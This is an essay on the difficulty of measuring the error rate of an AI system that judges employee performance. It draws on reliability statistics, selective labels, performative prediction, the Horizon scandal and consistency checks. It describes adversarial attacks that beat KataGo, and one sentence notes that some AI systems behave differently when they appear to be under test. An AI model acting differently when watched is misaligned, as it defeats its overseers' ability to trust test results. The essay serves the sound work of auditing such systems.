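Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. They also examined testing a program, fixing each bug and extrapolating from how quickly it improved, but found that the last bugs would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

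They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than in real use. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing take only 16 days. A system that judges performance seems at first to fit this description well, because it judges each person once a year and the firm could probably run thousands of old files through it in a day.

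However, somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. If the panel needs half a day per employee, 4,603 verdicts will take it about ten years of full-time work. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, says that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the scoring of the tests had become more important. These doubts are serious for a judge system, because a panel that is wrong once in 100 cases can hardly confirm that the system is wrong only once in 1,000.

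Combining several systems could produce very low error rates. Suppose the firm buys three judge systems from different vendors and follows the majority. If each errs once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together in only about three cases in a million. Under this assumption, the firm would need only a few thousand checked verdicts for each system to estimate its error rate, and could calculate the majority's error rate from those estimates.

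The three systems may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, an employee whose best work never reaches the records would be hard for any system to judge. To show that the three systems rarely fail together, the firm would have to count their joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as the combined system would have needed.

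A track record can still support modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where the people the machine replaces are known to fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Looking back in 2011, they complained that others had credited them with fixed numerical limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence one can practically collect. The firm can check a few hundred dismissals and could learn from them whether the system is wrong less than once in 100, but it cannot check enough to justify calling the system infallible.

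### Adding what is known beforehand

Before testing a system, a firm may know, for example, that the vendor checked parts of it thoroughly or sold similar systems that worked well. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Few people can honestly supply one, and the example of the two managers showed how much the choice of prior matters.

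Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this difficulty. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 80% sure the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for the kind of claim considered here, this worst-case prior puts all the probability on two error rates.

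When the record contains no errors, it is easy to see which two. Suppose the firm wants to claim that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst case puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the assessor's statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n correct verdicts, her confidence in the claim is at least

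0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

After 1,000 correct verdicts this comes to 91%. It reaches 95% after about 1,730, whereas the ordinary 95% bound needs 2,995. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but people use both to decide whether to accept a system. Prior knowledge reduces the testing needed only if there is enough of it. If the assessor had been only 50% sure to begin with, she would need about 3,270 correct verdicts, which is more than the ordinary bound requires.

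The method does little to support a claim of infallibility. An assessor who is 80% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000 has not specified how far below that it might be. However long the record, the method cannot guarantee any confidence in a tighter claim. Zhao and colleagues also note that even extensive evidence from past projects cannot distinguish systems without faults from systems whose faults cause extremely rare failures.

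The firm also needs grounds for the 80%. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A judge system has no obvious equivalent. The firm could look at the vendor's earlier products. Under a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that n out of n earlier products succeeded should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify 90%. But the earlier products must resemble the new one, and somebody must have established that they succeeded, which for judge systems requires solving the same verification problem.

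Salako (2025) extends the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* by calculating the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in the future. This is closer to what an employer wants to know than a bound on the error rate.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) examines how much an old record is worth in a new setting. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to make a claim about how it will perform in spring and summer. She is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 failure-free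 summer ones.

More winter driving would not have helped much. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter ones raised the guaranteed confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it was levelling off. Beyond that point, the assessor's assumptions limit the confidence, rather than the amount of old evidence. These figures come from a numerical illustration with chosen assumptions, so the firm can't reuse the eight-to-one ratio. The car's software also stayed the same throughout, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

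### What weakens a record

Updates are probably the biggest practical problem for a judge system. A track record applies only to the version that produced it, and a vendor may replace the underlying model several times between annual reviews. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one might be. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

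The firm can reduce this problem by keeping the files its panel has already scored and running them through each new version. The panel's scoring is the expensive part of the test, and it doesn't have to be repeated. But if the vendor has used those files to train or adjust the new version, good results on them may not carry over to other people's files.

The jobs that the system judges can also change. Littlewood and Strigini say that a test predicts reliability only if the test cases represent actual use, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Years of correct verdicts on call-centre staff would therefore be weak evidence that the system judges engineers correctly. Even the call-centre record could go out of date if the staff started working from home and left a different trail of messages.

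The calculations so far also assumed that errors are independent. Littlewood and Wright thought this reasonable for the reactor because demands on the shutdown system come far apart in time, but a judge system issues thousands of verdicts at once from the same records. Suppose the panel checks 1,000 verdicts by taking 40 whole teams of 25 people, and the system tends to get a team entirely right or entirely wrong, depending on how the team's manager keeps the files. The firm then has closer to 40 observations than 1,000, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 7%. Picking people at random from the whole firm avoids this problem for the current year's verdicts, but not for next year's, when a single new fault could affect hundreds of people.

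The bound is also much weaker for a small group. If 200 of the 10,000 employees have been on medical leave, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and 20 correct verdicts would only bound the group's error rate at 14%. Even if the panel checked all 200 and found no errors, the bound for similar people next year would be 1.5%, five times the bound for staff in general after 1,000 correct verdicts.

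The record should also show which way each error went. Safety monitors in self-driving cars, for example, can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records which lump these failures together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Similarly, a firm that records only "four errors in 50,000 verdicts" cannot tell how many of those errors led to wrongful dismissals.

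Some AI systems behave differently when they appear to be under test, so their test record may not show how they behave in actual use. Any track record also counts only the errors that somebody detects.

### Checking the system's stated confidence

A vendor might claim that the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong, rather than that the system is always right. If that confidence were calibrated, a firm using the system could leave the low-confidence cases to people. But checking calibration takes more data than checking accuracy, because the firm needs enough cases at each confidence level to compare the stated confidence with the actual results.

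Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, tries to work out how much more. The paper is a preprint by a single independent author, so its theorems deserve some caution until others have checked them. It also has some inconsistencies, such as different counts for the same experiment in the abstract and the results section. Its results concern calibration, not accuracy.

No method can detect that a system's confidence is off by an amount comparable to its error rate unless the number of checked cases multiplied by the error rate exceeds about 1. As Wang says, this makes better models harder to audit. A system that errs once in 10,000 cases, for example, will usually make no errors in a sample of 1,000, so the firm has nothing with which to compare the system's stated doubts.

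The smallest calibration error that one can reliably measure shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Halving the smallest measurable difference in accuracy takes four times as many. For a model that gets about 16% of the questions wrong on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest measurable difference at 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy.

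Suppose the firm's system is wrong in 5% of cases, and the firm wants to know its calibration to within two percentage points. The panel would have to check about 6,250 verdicts, according to Wang's rule for choosing a sample size (with its constants set to 1). Checking about 475 would be enough to measure accuracy. To check calibration for a group that makes up 5% of staff, the panel would need a random sample 20 times as large, or 125,000 verdicts, which the firm would take more than twelve years to accumulate. If the system's calibration drifted, the result would be out of date long before then.

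The firm can do better by choosing which verdicts to check. If the panel concentrates on the levels of confidence where the results so far are most informative, the measurable error shrinks with the square root of the sample size instead of the cube root. In one of Wang's examples, with 10,000 cases, this is about five times as efficient, and experiments with three language models on MMLU roughly matched the predicted improvement. (The paper also argues that a system's calibration cannot be measured at all without correct answers, which is a matter for checks of another kind.)

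### Errors that somebody goes looking for

An error rate measures how often the system is wrong on the cases that happen to turn up. Someone who wants the system to fail can search for a case it gets wrong, and even a very low error rate is weak evidence of how hard that search will be.

The best-known demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Go programs had been beating the best human players for years when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest one publicly available. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, letting it play against a fixed copy and query the copy's neural network. Training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman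 level.

Even amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go, but it exploited a weakness in KataGo. It got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

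Wang and colleagues first found a cruder trick, which got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. They blocked it with a simple rule, then found the ring trick by repeating the attack against the protected version. So removing a known weakness did not show that KataGo had no others.

KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo defended well against the original attacker, but not against newly trained ones. One beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a stronger version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily.

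For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to resist. Afterwards it reliably beat all the earlier attackers, given a moderate amount of search. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games, again with a ring. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, in case the design was to blame, and rings beat that too. The defences generally made new attacks take more effort or work less well when the program searched deeply, but none held against an attacker trained specifically to defeat it.

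Go should have been an easy case, because the rules are exact, the possible moves are limited, and amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. A system that judges employees reads free text, some of it written by the employees themselves, who have a good reason to find out what it rewards. If certain phrases in a self-assessment reliably produce "meets the standard", a record from before anyone discovered them will not show the problem. Employees get one verdict a year, so they have fewer chances to experiment than the Go researchers, who could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the system. But if the firm's system runs on a publicly available model, employees can also experiment at home.

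## How wrong verdicts come to light, and why many do not

An error counts against a system only if somebody finds it. Suppose one of the firm's 500 dismissals is a mistake, because the woman did good work all year but most of it was never recorded. Another year in the job might have shown this, but she has been dismissed. She can complain, but the evidence is on the firm's computers, which she can no longer access. Her old manager may think well of her but assume the system detected something he missed.

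If the system wrongly passes someone, the firm has at least a year to notice the error, whereas it no longer sees the work of someone it has dismissed. Any record of known errors will therefore probably include too few mistaken dismissals.

### The people nobody sees again

Statisticians call this the "selective labels" problem, where a label is the outcome used to score a prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the bail example that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether he turns up for trial and whether he commits another crime, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. The same problem arises wherever an institution screens people in or out, such as when an employer rejects applicants or dismisses staff.

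"Does not meet the standard" is partly a verdict about last year's performance, which a panel can check by re-examining the files. But the firm dismisses people because it expects them to keep falling short, and no file shows whether someone who was dismissed would have done so.

Let X be what the records contain about a person, let Y = 1 mean that the person would do well next year, and let D = 1 mean that the firm keeps them. The firm wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that someone with a given record would do well. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on observed outcomes instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for someone with that record whom a human also chose to keep. The two can differ a lot. For example, a manager who has watched people work may keep only the better half of those with poor records.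 A system trained on the outcomes of the people she kept would then predict that people with poor records do almost as well as everyone else.

Without further assumptions, the firm can only work out a range for the system's error rate. Suppose it follows the 9,500 people who passed and finds that the system was wrong about 95 of them. If all 500 dismissals were right, the system made 95 errors in 10,000 verdicts, or about 1%. If all 500 were wrong, it made 595, or about 6%. Following the 9,500 more closely would not show how many of the dismissals were wrong.

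Comparing decision-makers is one way to learn more. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, did this with bail data. Defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the lenient judges' cases gave some idea of how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

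The same method would work in a firm whose managers still made the decisions. Suppose two managers each get 1,000 randomly assigned employees. The strict one dismisses 60 and the lenient one 20. A year later, 47 of the strict manager's remaining employees and 63 of the lenient manager's have fallen short. The lenient manager kept 40 more people, and 16 more fell short, so about 24 of the 40 additional people the strict manager dismissed would apparently have done well. This assumes that the strict manager would also have dismissed everyone the lenient one did, and that people work equally well under both. Even then, the comparison provides no evidence about the 20 people both would have dismissed.

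A firm that replaces all its managers with one judge system loses this source of evidence, because the system applies the same cut-off to everyone. But if the system decides from the records alone, the firm has all the information the system used. Human decision-makers often know things that the records omit, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that such things may affect both the decision and the outcome.

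This is still not enough. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets definite answers rather than ranges under two assumptions. Among people with the same records, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and whatever a person's records, the decision must have some chance of going either way. A judge system with a fixed cut-off meets the first assumption but not the second, because it dismisses everyone whose records look bad enough, leaving nobody with such records whose later work the firm could examine.

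Some researchers fill in missing outcomes using the opinions of experts. If several experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the researchers record the outcome as bad. This is reasonable for a bank that only wants a usable model, but less useful for finding wrong verdicts, because a prejudice that all the experts share would count as the correct answer.

### Verdicts that help to bring about what they predict

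People who stay in their jobs can prove a verdict wrong, but the verdict may also affect how well they do. A saleswoman with a low rating may lose her best accounts to a colleague and get less of her manager's time. If she then sells less, the rating will look right even if it was wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They study what happens when a developer notices that a model no longer fits the data and, as is usual, retrains it on newer data.

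A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the system predicts, for a certain group of employees, the chance p that each will fall short next year. If nobody saw the predictions, 20% of the group would fall short. But managers do see them, and neglect people who seem likely to fail, so that

chance of falling short = 0.2 + 0.5 × p

The vendor starts with p = 0.2, the correct figure for an undisturbed workplace. That year 30% fall short, so the vendor retrains the system to predict 30%. The next year 35% fall short, then 37.5%, and eventually both the prediction and the outcome settle at 40%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point "performatively stable", meaning that the predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them. Further retraining changes nothing, and the system passes every test of calibration, yet half of these failures would not have happened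 without the predictions.

If the managers react more strongly, so that 0.5 becomes 0.8, retraining raises the prediction to 1. The system then predicts that everyone in the group will fall short, and everyone does. Its track record is perfect, even though 80% of the group would have done well if left alone.

These coefficients are invented, and the effect can also work in the opposite direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Similarly, a low rating may lead a manager to coach someone who then improves, which makes a correct rating look like a mistake. A firm could measure the effect by hiding the ratings from a random half of its managers for a year and comparing how low-rated people do under each group of managers.

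### What reaches the record

If nobody ever overturns a correct verdict, then

observed error rate = true error rate × chance of detection

Suppose 25 of the firm's 500 dismissals, or 5%, are wrong. If one in five of these wrong dismissals is eventually overturned, the record contains five known errors, an observed error rate of 1%.

The firm cannot infer the true error rate from the 1% unless it knows the chance of detection. If one wrong dismissal in five is discovered, the true rate is 5%, and if only one in 50 is, the true rate is 50%. The same problem arises if the firm reversed none of the 500. The 3/n bound would then put the observed error rate below 0.6%, but the true rate could still be as high as 3% with one error in five detected, or 30% with one in 50.

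Differences in detection can also look like differences in accuracy. If the firm makes complaining harder, and half as many wrong dismissals come to light, the observed rate drops to 0.5% and the system seems to have improved. Or suppose that, because executives can afford lawyers, a wrongly dismissed executive has a one in three chance of getting the decision reversed, while a warehouse worker has a one in ten chance. The system will seem over three times as likely to be wrong about executives, even if it is equally accurate for both groups.

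Firms sometimes reverse correct verdicts too, perhaps to avoid a lawsuit. If this happened to 1% of the 475 correct dismissals, it would add about five reversals and bring the recorded rate to 2%. The number of reversals therefore can't be treated even as a minimum for the number of errors unless someone has investigated why each reversal happened.

### When people presume the computer is right

The chance of detecting a wrong verdict depends partly on how much reviewers trust the system. Suppose a dismissed man produces evidence that is 20 times as likely to exist if the verdict was wrong as if it was right. A reviewer who thinks that one dismissal in 20 is wrong starts with odds of 1 to 19 that this one is wrong. The evidence raises those odds to 20 to 19, so she concludes that the verdict is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A reviewer who thinks that one dismissal in 1,000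 is wrong ends with odds of 20 to 999, so he still thinks there is a 98% chance that the system was right, and he upholds the dismissal. If all the reviewers are like him, they will overturn very few dismissals, and the small number of reversals will seem to justify their trust.

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how long this can go on. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. The people who ran local branches, called subpostmasters, used it for their accounts, and from 1999 the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft and fraud because Horizon appeared to show money missing. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the number convicted between 2000 and 2015 at more than 700. Computer Weekly's *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* says that the law Parliament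 later passed to overturn the convictions covered about 900. (The larger figure may include cases that other bodies prosecuted.)

English law had changed just as the prosecutions began. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer's output in court had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed this on the Law Commission's advice. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If somebody shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on its output must prove that it was working correctly.

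A subpostmaster could hardly produce such evidence. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* reports that users could not readily see the effects of Horizon's bugs. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew of bugs that users could not see but did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

It is less clear how much the legal rule itself contributed. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in proceedings against a subpostmaster. The rule may still have mattered, because it relieved the Post Office of having to prove that Horizon worked. But a court that trusted computers might not have required that proof even without the rule, and an employer who believes a vendor's claim of infallibility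 might not ask for proof either.

A group of subpostmasters exposed the errors through a civil case. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The courts began to overturn convictions only after this judgment, so for about 20 years a count of overturned convictions would have shown no Horizon errors. More than 100 appeals succeeded, and in 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions by statute.

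The presumption outlasted the scandal and was still in place in March 2026. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed instead to abolish the presumption and admit disputed computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable, or thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure, Lord Arbuthnot told the House in the debate published by Parallel Parliament. Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister saying that in Germany systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output.

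Even section 69 would not help much with an AI system that judges performance, because it concerned whether the computer was operating properly. An AI system can operate exactly as its developers intended and still misjudge somebody. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government's consultation, calls both section 69 and the present rule outdated because AI systems now produce uncertain outputs that people use as evidence.

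The subpostmasters also had an advantage that the firm's employees lack. Whether money was missing from a branch was a question of fact, and an expert with access could trace how Horizon had arrived at its figure. The firm cannot check a verdict on teamwork in either of these ways.

### An error the vendor found

Sometimes an error comes to light without any complaint. In 2013 the public schools in Washington, D.C. announced that they had given 44 teachers the wrong rating for the previous school year. For some teachers, 35% of the rating came from a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much the teacher had improved pupils' test results. The contractor that calculated these scores, Mathematica Policy Research, had made a programming error. Ujifusa (2013), in *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers*, reports that 22 of the ratings were too low and 22 too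 high. The schools had fired one teacher because of the error.

Officials emphasised that the mistake affected 44 of 4,000 teachers, or about 1%. But most of the 4,000 had no value-added score, so the error could not have affected them. It affected 10% of those who did have one. An employer could similarly quote a lower error rate for its judge system by, for example, dividing the known wrongful dismissals by 10,000 verdicts instead of 500 dismissals.

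Mathematica found the mistake itself, according to an official email quoted in HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative*. Complaints would probably have revealed at most half of the wrong ratings, since the 22 teachers whose ratings were too high had no reason to complain. The schools let those teachers keep the higher ratings. *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed-Up DC IMPACT Ratings* (Hess, 2013) reports that the schools also offered the dismissed teacher the job back.

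Mathematica could find the error because a value-added score comes from an explicit formula. Somebody could repeat the calculation, get a different number and know which one was right. If a judge system reads a thousand messages and concludes that someone is a poor colleague, there is no such calculation to repeat, and running the system again will probably produce the same verdict.

### Looking for errors on purpose

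To learn its true error rate, a firm has to look for errors in cases where nobody has complained. The least disruptive method is blind re-rating, in which people judge a random sample of files without knowing what the system decided. The panel could review 299 of the 500 dismissals, enough to support an upper bound of one in 100 on the error rate if it finds no errors. The sample should also include a similar number of files of people who passed, since otherwise the panel could guess the verdicts. At half a day per file, the review would take about 300 working days. It should happen before the dismissals take effect, while the people concerned can still answer questions.

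The results would also let the firm estimate its chance of detecting an error. Suppose the panel had checked last year's dismissals instead and found 15 errors among the 299, and the firm had already reversed three of them after complaints. Complaints would then reveal about one error in five. The firm could also show the system's verdicts to a random half of the reviewers. If those who see the verdict disagree with 2% of the dismissals, and those who do not see it disagree with 8%, knowing the verdict suppresses most of the disagreement.

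Blind reviewers still depend on the files, so if someone's best work is missing from them, the panel will probably repeat the system's mistake. Some disagreements will also come from different views of the standard rather than from errors.

To find out how people the system would dismiss would have done, the firm has to keep some of them. It could pick 50 of the 500 at random and give them another year, without telling their managers that the system had given them a failing verdict. This gives people with bad records a chance of staying, which the fixed cut-off had removed. If 5% of the dismissals are wrong, the firm should expect two or three of the 50 to do well.

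This experiment would be expensive and its result imprecise. If two of the 50 people do well, the true share could be from about 0.5% to 14%, with 95% confidence. If each of the other 48 costs the firm £10,000 more than a satisfactory replacement would, the experiment costs £480,000. The firm could reduce the cost by keeping only people just below the cut-off, but then it would learn nothing about those further down. And someone who does well in the extra year may have improved, so her success does not prove that last year's verdict was wrong.

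In some jobs, testing a verdict by letting people work despite it can harm others. A hospital should not let surgeons it believes are dangerous keep operating just to measure its error rate. But for an entry-level office job, it seems reasonable to hire a few random applicants whom the system would have rejected, to learn whether it rejects good people. The random choice might seem unfair to the applicants it leaves out, but the ordinary procedure would have rejected them too.

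### A randomised experiment on job interviews

A firm can also randomly assign people to different procedures and compare the results. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, did this with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. A human recruiter interviewed 13,557 of them, and an AI voice system interviewed 40,103. The rest could choose between the two, and 78% chose the AI.

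The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It did not decide anything. A human recruiter reviewed every interview along with a standardised test and made the hiring decision. The company's recruiters mostly expected the AI interviews to be worse, but the results favoured them:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
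|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are relative increases of 12%, 18% and 17%, and chance is very unlikely to explain them. The comparison also includes everyone the researchers randomised, so it avoids the bias that can arise when applicants drop out. In *Better Together* (2025), another experiment, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it, and they may well have differed from the rest.

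The random assignment gives some evidence about people the recruiters would otherwise have rejected. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 104 more offers, 99 more people starting work and 80 more still employed after a month. If these were people who would have got no offer after a human interview, most of them succeeded by the company's own measure. But the AI interviews may also have changed which people got offers, and the totals cannot show how often this happened.

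Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gathered better information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, and drew out more of the kind of conversation that was associated with offers after human interviews. However, the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They also reviewed the AI's interviews without having taken part in them, whereas the only human interviews they assessed were their own. They gave the AI's applicants higher interview scores, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from the interviews and how much from the different way of reviewing them.

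Staying for a month is also a weak measure of success, because people can stay without doing good work and a good employee may leave for a better job. In both groups, nearly 59% of those who left did so voluntarily. About 82% of the people who started work in each group stayed for a month, so the higher retention among applicants came from more of them starting. In their 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, which is reassuring about those who got jobs.

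More than 90% of the applicants in each group got no offer, and the company did not hire a random sample of them to see how they would do. The experiment therefore shows that one interview method led to more hires who lasted a month, but not how many good applicants the recruiters rejected under either method.

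## Checks that need no correct answer

Random samples, blind panels and extra years in the job are expensive because somebody has to find out whether each verdict was right. Some errors can be detected without knowing the right verdict. If the judge system passes a woman's file on Monday and fails an exact copy on Tuesday, one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for testing AI systems that judge better than people do. The tester looks for inputs x₁, x₂, … that stand in some relation P, chosen so that the correct answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in a relation Q:

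P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

If a system's answers break a rule that correct answers must satisfy together, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. It should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team eliminated there cannot win. If it gives 40%, people can tell before the tournament that it has made a mistake.

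Checking whether the system gives identical files the same verdict suits performance ratings because it avoids much of the dispute about what standard to apply. Two managers who disagree about how many missed deadlines are too many can still agree that the verdicts should match.

A consistency check also sets limits on the error rate, though they are wide. Suppose the firm submits 1,000 files twice and gets opposite verdicts on 60 of them. Only two verdicts are possible, so exactly one in each opposite pair is wrong, which makes 60 errors. In each of the other 940 pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong. The error rate over all 2,000 verdicts is therefore at least 3% and at most 97%. For a system that gives the same verdict both times on every file, the limits are 0% and 100%.

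### What the checks found in chess

Chess programs are a good test of the method. They play far better than any person, so nobody can say exactly how good a position is, but the rules of chess guarantee that certain positions are equally good. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They checked four rules:

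| Change that should make little or no difference | Positions tested | Ratings more than 0.05 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

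Large contradictions were rare, but they appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), and Leela was badly wrong about at least one version of each. The rotation check had more chances to find a contradiction because it compared several versions of every board and kept the largest difference. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black no chance.

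Fluri and colleagues then chose boards with a genetic algorithm instead of at random. The algorithm repeatedly alters the boards that have produced the largest contradictions so far. Differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% of boards to 0.09%, but differences above 0.05 became less common. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

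Another leading program, Stockfish, also broke all four rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later replication of similar tests, in which Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched more deeply. For each position, the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth. A firm should therefore test its judge system at the settings it pays for, since a vendor could demonstrate a slower, more consistent version and sell a cheaper one.

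Language models do much worse at this than chess programs. Hu and colleagues gave six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 positions without pawns and a rotated copy of each. No model scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly rejected the rotated position as illegal, in many cases because they counted two kings of the same colour where there was only one. Five of the six models ran without step-by-step reasoning and could probably have done better with it. One model's average contradiction was calculated from only 32 of the 500 pairs, because the others included a missing answer or an extreme score. A firm that leaves missing verdicts out of its own test could hide most of the failures in the same way.

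### Four checks on an employee's file

The firm can design such checks for its own files. The tester copies a real file, changes one thing in the copy, and has the system judge both. Software testers call this "metamorphic testing", and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses it to audit AI systems that screen job applicants.

The easiest change is to shuffle the documents in the file, leaving the dates on them. The assumption is that their order should not affect the verdict. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested presentation more broadly in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 job candidates and wrote each one's résumé in five forms, including a wordier one, one polished as if by AI and one garbled as if by file conversion. An automatic filter removed versions that changed the facts. When six small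 open models scored the résumés, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates came out differently after a change of form.

Larger models are probably more consistent, but rewording a problem can still change their answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found GPT-5.4 only 50% consistent on reworded logic problems with stacked negations, and at least 84% consistent on the other kinds of problem.

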